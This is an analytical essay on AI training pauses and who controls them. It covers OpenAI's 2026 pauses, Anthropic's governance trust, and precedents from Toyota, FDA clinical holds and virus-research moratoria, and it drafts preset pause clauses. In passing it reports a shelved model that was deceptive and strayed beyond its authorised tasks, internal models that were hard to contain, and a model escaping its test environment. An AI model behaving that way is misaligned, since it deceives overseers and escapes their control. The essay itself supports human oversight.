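Reuters reported on 28 September that, during the second pause, OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive than it should have been and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

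OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so shelving GPT-6.1 delayed it by about a month. Because OpenAI replaced the model rather than publicly fixing it, it never had to say what would have made GPT-6.1 acceptable. Still, giving up a flagship launch is a more visible sacrifice than delaying a training run that customers don't know about.

On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the companies' public ones, and had proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. They were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model inside the company does not by itself make it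 safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases.

Employees have the best chance of enforcing a pause. In November 2023 OpenAI's staff defeated their board by threatening to leave, and a similar threat could make a company stop training. This would be harder to organise. In 2023 nearly all the staff wanted the same thing and Microsoft had offered them all jobs, but the employees in Axios's report disagree about what should happen, and those who want training to stop have no obvious employer to go to.

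The changes at Anthropic make this harder still. Staff can formally report breaches of the scaling policy, but continuing to train a dangerous model is no longer a breach, except in the two cases in the appendix. Version 3.0 of the policy promised full risk reports to all staff with ordinary clearance. Since July, the company has had to show them to at least 200 employees, and the rest receive a version with a few passages removed. Anthropic says some of the information is too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company, but a debate about stopping would be better informed if more participants could read the full reports.

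### Did the pauses strengthen the practice?

OpenAI showed that a leading AI company can stop training and survive. It kept its customers, released a new flagship model within two months of the second halt, and did not obviously fall behind. This counts against the most pessimistic version of Anthropic's argument, in which any company that stops alone leaves its rivals to shape the future. It doesn't refute the whole argument, because Anthropic was worried about safeguards that might take years to build, and two halts of a couple of weeks reveal little about how a year-long halt would affect a company.

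Even the short halts may have been easier than they look. In September OpenAI lacked the computing power to serve every customer who wanted Astra, and chips that aren't training a model can serve customers instead. A company with spare chips and a rival about to launch would find it harder to stop training.

The second pause is better evidence that OpenAI had become more willing to pause. It came 38 days after the first was announced, and followed an incident that the company rated as less serious. If OpenAI had found the first pause intolerable, it would probably have looked for a reason to treat the second incident as minor. But outside pressure had also grown. Former researchers had issued widely shared warnings, employees had resigned, and lawmakers were calling on the laboratories to slow down. Perhaps OpenAI would have paused in late September even if it had never done so before.

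It is much less clear that anybody gained power over OpenAI. The company decided to stop, set the condition for restarting, judged that it had met the condition and chose when to tell the public. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, has not publicly taken responsibility for either pause. Nobody is known to have resisted either pause, so neither was a contested use or tested whether managers would obey an independent overseer. They may still refuse to stop when they disagree with an overseer's decision.

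The pauses could still help an overseer later. Staff now know how to halt a large training run and restart it, so managers can't easily claim that it is impossible. OpenAI has also said that it expects to pause again, so it would need to explain a refusal to do so after a worse incident. These modest gains depend on people outside the company learning about the incident.

### Should governments decide?

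Anthropic's policy contains an argument for taking decisions about pauses away from companies. Version 3.0 states that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to govern all leading developers, deciding which of them must show that their systems are safe and whether their arguments are good enough. It also states that national rules should be similar, so that countries do not compete by lowering their standards. A binding rule would address Anthropic's worry about stopping alone, since its competitors would have to stop too. It would also give the decision to restart to someone who does not profit from it.

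Some critics find this argument too convenient coming from Anthropic. They say the company helps create the political climate it blames, and should tell the public plainly that a pause is possible and desirable. Defenders reply that the company already publishes its risks and its recommendations for the industry, and that a lone developer calling for a halt would look alarmist while the evidence remains ambiguous. Both sides agree that companies cannot be left to settle the matter alone.

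Government control has its own problems. The American order of June 2026 stopped two models within hours, but officials announced no condition for lifting it and gave little explanation when they lifted it. A national regulator can't halt a laboratory in another country, so competition would still be a problem, but between states. The regulator would also have to rely on the companies for much of its information. OpenAI's monitors noticed the incident of 20 September within 15 minutes, but the public only heard about it from OpenAI five days later.

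## Routine use, preset triggers and restart rules

In 2026 OpenAI itself decided when to pause its training and when to resume. Car factories, drug regulators and research funders have used halts for decades, and most of them decide in advance who can call a halt and who can end it. These arrangements help explain why people keep using some stopping powers while others lapse, though nobody designed them to restore an overseer's power after it had lost a dispute.

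### Toyota's line-stop cord

A worker on a Toyota assembly line who notices a problem can pull an andon cord. According to LeanBlog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026), the pull lights a lamp on a signboard, and a supervisor hurries to the workstation. The line keeps moving to a fixed position, where everyone has finished one complete job, and stops there only if the problem remains. The supervisor has perhaps 5 to 30 seconds to prevent a stop (LeanBlog, 2026).

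Because of the delay, a pull usually leads only to a short visit from the supervisor, so a worker who isn't sure whether a part is loose can pull anyway.

Workers at one Toyota plant pulled the andon cord about 2,000 times a week, according to a 2007 BBC report cited in LeanBlog's *What Is an Andon Cord?* (2012). If the plant ran ten eight-hour shifts a week, that averages one pull every 2.4 minutes. Workers at a Ford truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled theirs about twice a week.

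Although the Dearborn plant was new, the report blamed generations of mistrust between workers and managers. Jeffrey Liker, who has written several books on Toyota, told LeanBlog (2007) that Ford had worked with former Toyota people for a couple of years before the opening. It had also trained team leaders and kept them free to answer pulls. So Ford had copied both the cord and the way Toyota responded to pulls, but workers still hardly used the cord. Two plants in a news report are weak evidence, and the report gives no defect rates, but fewer defects could hardly explain a thousandfold gap in pulls.

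Workers also stop pulling the cord for reasons other than fear. LeanBlog's *Where Was Toyota’s First Andon Cord?* (2026) describes companies that install a cord but leave nobody free to answer it, or treat every interruption as a failure to meet the production target. Workers give up on the cord, so its use lapses even though the cord and light still work. Ordering workers to pull it may not help either. The Shingo Institute's *Psychological Safety* suggests that a rigid command could itself make them reluctant, whereas Toyota's workers regard pulling the cord as an ordinary part of the job.

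Frequent small uses could restore some of the confidence an overseer loses after a defeat. In the threshold model, one reversal cut a new overseer's estimate of its chances to 0.30. Twenty minor requests that managers obeyed would raise the estimate to 0.65 if each counted a tenth as much as a serious case. If each counted only a fiftieth as much, the estimate would reach 0.42, just short of the 0.44 needed to act again.

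How much a small success should count depends on why managers obeyed. Toyota's managers want to hear about defects early because a fault costs more to fix once the car is finished. An executive who grants a safety committee two more days of testing may have no such reason to accept a three-month delay.

### The drug regulator's clinical holds

A company that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States must first apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has 30 days to review the application. The agency can impose a clinical hold, which FDA's *IND Application Procedures* defines as an order to delay a proposed study or suspend an ongoing one.

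The agency first tries to settle the matter by discussion, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk. If it imposes a hold, it must explain why in writing within 30 days. The company must then answer every point, and the agency has 30 days to reply to a complete answer. The study stays stopped until the agency says it may proceed, even if the agency's reply is late. A company that disagrees can appeal within the agency.

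The burden of proof therefore falls on the company, which has the data and wants the study to resume, while the agency only has to judge the company's answer.

Clinical holds are common. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Tweaks IND Clinical Hold Policy As Number Of Holds Rises* reports 380 by the FDA's drug centre in fiscal 2022, the most in 12 years. Holds on gene and cell therapies, which a different centre handles, fell to 70 that year, 52% below the 2018 figure. Figures the agency released under freedom-of-information law are higher, with 747 holds in 2022 and an average of 664 a year over the previous five years, so the counts evidently cover different things. Of 956 cancer products whose makers applied between 2014 and 2017, the agency put 75 (about 8%) on hold. Two-thirds of those holds came before the first trial began.

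Many of the reasons for holds are technical. Chatterjee, Yang and colleagues studied the manufacturing and quality faults behind holds in a period when the agency stopped 147 commercial and 211 research applications. But the agency can also act on very little evidence when the danger is serious. In January 2026 it put two of Regenxbio's gene therapies on hold after a preliminary analysis of one tumour in one trial participant, who had received only one of the therapies, BioWorld reported.

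The rules set no maximum length for a hold. If all the studies under an application stay on hold for a year, the agency may declare the application inactive. The agency lifted its hold on GH Research's depression drug after more than two years. *Responding to a Clinical Hold* (2024), a guide from NIH, the government's medical research agency, warns that a hold can significantly extend a drug's development and raise its cost, particularly for small companies.

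Lifting a hold does not look like a defeat for the FDA, because everyone knows from the start that the company may satisfy the agency's concerns. Companies also have a strong reason to obey, since they will need the FDA's approval to sell the drug and their competitors face the same rules in the American market. An overseer inside a single AI company has neither advantage. Holds can also harm patients by delaying a treatment that turns out to work, and that harm is much harder to count than injuries in a trial.

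### The pause on risky virus research

In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments that it expected to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses behind SARS and MERS, more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It asked scientists already doing such work to stop voluntarily. Accidents with anthrax and bird flu at government laboratories had caused alarm that summer.

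Under its restart rule, the pause would last until the government had finished a public review and adopted a new policy on this kind of research, often called gain-of-function research. An advisory board made its recommendations in May 2016. The health department published the new policy on 19 December 2017, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) lifted the pause that day, after 38 months. The pause had initially stopped 21 projects, and NIH had exempted ten of them before lifting it.

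This halt ended when its announced condition was met, so it counts as having run its course rather than having been reversed. But laboratories could do nothing to end it sooner. A company with a drug on hold can run another experiment to help get the hold lifted, whereas a virologist in 2015 had to wait for officials to write a policy, however safe her laboratory was.

The review system that replaced the pause was supposed to examine dangerous projects one at a time. A project reached the health department's panel only if the funding agency decided that it was "reasonably anticipated" to create or use an enhanced pandemic virus. By early 2023 the panel had reviewed just three projects. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the department had not explained what "reasonably anticipated" meant. With so few reviews, nobody could tell whether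 there were few dangerous proposals or the vague test had let too many through without review.

A trigger can be unclear even when it specifies a number, as a dispute over one grant shows. In 2016 NIH allowed EcoHealth Alliance, an American nonprofit, to continue funding coronavirus experiments in Wuhan, China, on the condition that the researchers stop and report it if a modified virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In a later experiment, mice infected with a modified virus had far higher levels of virus in the first days than mice infected with the original. NIH said in 2021 that EcoHealth had failed to report this immediately. EcoHealth answered that it had sent NIH the data in 2018, that the researchers had measured viral genetic material and not growth, and that the difference had disappeared by the end of the experiment. The condition didn't specify which measurement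 counted, and it relied on the people it restricted to notice when they had crossed the limit.

On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered a new pause on federally funded research of this kind in the United States, and an end to funding for it in China, Iran and other countries with inadequate oversight. The pause was again to last until a new policy was ready, but this time the order gave the White House science office 120 days to write one. NIH suspended dozens of projects that summer. The deadline passed in September without a policy. The order had not said what would happen in that case, so the projects stayed suspended.

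### Anthropic's untested trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has much more power than a worker with a cord, but nothing public shows that it has ever used that power against resistance. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for its stock-market listing, the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. Its power comes from a single share with no financial value and no vote on other matters. Lichtenberg (2026) adds in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the share never expires.

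The trustees cannot directly order the company to stop training a model. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that the filing denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can block important decisions, but the trust would have to work through the directors. If the directors refused, the trustees could replace them, and the new directors could then overrule or dismiss the chief executive. That would take at least days and would resemble what OpenAI's board attempted in 2023.

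An empty board seat can change who decides such a fight. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described a board of seven seats in early October, four of them belonging to the trust. One of those four had been vacant since May. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks ties unless he has a conflict of interest. If the trust's three directors had voted for a halt that month and the other three had voted against it, Amodei would have had the deciding vote on whether to stop his own company. The trustees could have prevented such a tie by filling the seat.

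Critics have long doubted how secure the trust is. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by advisers who worked on the design, explained that a supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers. They presented this as a safeguard against the trustees and said the required majority would grow over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that outsiders could not judge the safeguard without knowing how large the majority had to be and who held the shares.

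An older version of the company's charter offered some protection, because changing the trust's role in the charter also required approval from 75% of the board, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. On a board of seven that means six votes, so at least three of the trust's four directors would have had to agree. But the rule didn't cover the separate agreement that governs the trust, and Anthropic has since amended the charter.

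The agreement remained private until 26 October, when Anthropic filed it along with the founders' agreement, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The seven founders will share 50.1% of the general vote, and employees will get a special class of stock that votes only on certain matters.

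This gives the staff a formal part in the kind of conflict that OpenAI's employees won by threatening to leave. Employees who wanted a halt could refuse to join the founders against the trust, while those worried about their shares could help defeat the trust. Rijo notes that anyone who joins a competitor loses the voting stock, so employees would have to stay to have a say.

The founders' share disappears once fewer than three of them have remained in their holding company for 90 days. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after that, but thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. Its four current members are Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Ben Bernanke, a former central banker; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. A fifth seat is empty. The board's safety and risk committee is closer to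 daily decisions. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) lists its members as Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps told ABC News (*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026) that the real test will come if public benefit becomes costly. The trustees have little chance to practise for that test. Choosing directors is routine but provokes no resistance, and removing them would be an enormous step. The trustees do receive advance notice of some major actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, according to loops. If they regularly asked the board to hold such an action until it had answered their questions, both sides would learn how a delay works before a dangerous action came up.

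### One pause clause in two versions

Imagine an AI company that wants to promise a pause. Its lawyers draft a discretionary clause:

> We will pause training if the chief executive and the head of safety judge that our safeguards are no longer adequate for a model's abilities. We will resume when they are confident the safeguards are adequate.

Its safety staff propose a preset clause instead:

> We will stop training within 24 hours if a model breaks out of its test environment in 20% or more of 200 attempts. The recorded result counts until the outside reviewer rules on it. Training will stay stopped until the reviewer approves a restart in writing, and the reviewer will rule within 30 days of receiving our complete answer. We will publish our reasons within 7 days of stopping, and the reviewer will publish its reasons within 7 days of each ruling.

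One Monday the model breaks out in 44 of 200 attempts, or 22%. The engineers object that a technician had mistakenly left a network connection open in six of those 44. Without those six, the count is 38, or 19%. The company plans to launch the model next month.

Under the discretionary clause, the chief executive and the head of safety hear a reasonable explanation from the engineers on Tuesday, so they let training continue. They may well be right, but even if they are wrong they have broken no promise, and an employee who disagrees can complain only about their judgement. Nobody outside the company learns that the test took place. If they pause instead, they can restart ten days later because they feel confident, and nobody can check that decision either.

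Under the preset clause, training stops by Tuesday, and the argument about the open connection goes to the reviewer. The company publishes its reasons by the following Monday, including the engineers' objection. The reviewer closes the connection and repeats the test. Suppose the model now succeeds in 35 of 200 attempts, or 17.5%. The reviewer approves a restart on the twelfth day, and the reasons become public a week later. With 45 successes, the company would have had to improve its safeguards and apply again, much like a drug company whose trial is on hold.

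Unlike the virus researchers' tenfold limit, the preset clause specifies what happens during a dispute. The company could still fail to record a bad result, so the test software should send every result to the reviewer automatically. The company could also dismiss a stubborn reviewer or stop paying them. Appointing the reviewer for a fixed term that runs until the end of any halt, and paying the fee in advance, would prevent a repeat of what happened to the SADC judges and reduce the kind of pressure that Meta's budget puts on its Oversight Board.

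A company that has decided to break its word can ignore either clause. But if it ignores the preset one, a reviewer will know the result and will have promised to publish. Employees, directors and regulators would then all learn of the breach at the same time, which helps people who will act only if they expect others to act too.

### Objections to fixed rules

Rigid triggers produce false alarms. A model with a true success rate of 17% will reach the 20% limit by chance in about 15% of tests of 200 attempts. With one test a month, the company can expect nearly two false alarms a year. If each one halts training for 12 days, the company would lose about 22 days of training, or 6% of the year.

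The company could require a second failed test before it stops. That would cut false alarms to about 2% of tests but miss more real dangers. A model with a true rate of 23% passes a single test about 14% of the time. If stopping required two failed tests, the company would miss that model about 26% of the time. Under the preset clause, the company stops after the first failed test and repeats the test during the halt. This keeps the more sensitive alarm but loses days to halts.

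A fixed test may also measure the wrong thing. Engineers can train a model until it passes without making it much safer, and a new danger may have no test. The company therefore needs some discretion to stop for other reasons. It less clearly needs discretion to continue after a failed test, since it can take its argument to the reviewer.

Frequent halts can become a formality. If the reviewer approves every restart on the twelfth day, engineers will start to schedule around the halt, and the reviewer may stop looking closely. Toyota's cord avoids this because a supervisor comes to deal with an actual fault. A company could watch for the problem by publishing the share of halts that led to a change in the model or its safeguards. A share near zero would suggest that the limit was too low or that the review had become a formality. A high share would be a reason to keep the halts, even if most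 of the changes were small.

The objection about competitors is harder to answer. Anthropic gave it as a reason for withdrawing its own promise to pause, and Mowshowitz thinks the October filing confirms that the company will accept embedded outside evaluators but will not slow down alone. A leading company could probably tolerate losing 6% of the year to false alarms. It might not be able to tolerate a genuine alarm that took a year to resolve, which is the case where the clause would matter most.

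The examples from other fields are only partly reassuring about a company that acts alone. Toyota binds only itself, but it gains from stopping because it ships fewer faulty cars. The FDA's holds apply to every company that wants to test drugs on Americans. The virus pause comes closest to a company acting alone, since it covered only US government-funded work, and laboratories with private or foreign money could continue.

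Several companies could adopt the same clause and make it binding only once all of them had signed. None would then risk stopping alone, but the last to sign could delay the clause for everyone. A company could also promise unconditionally to stop for up to 30 days and make any longer halt conditional on its rivals stopping too. Most false alarms would be resolved within that time, and the reviewer would have published the evidence before anyone had to decide whether competition justified resuming work.
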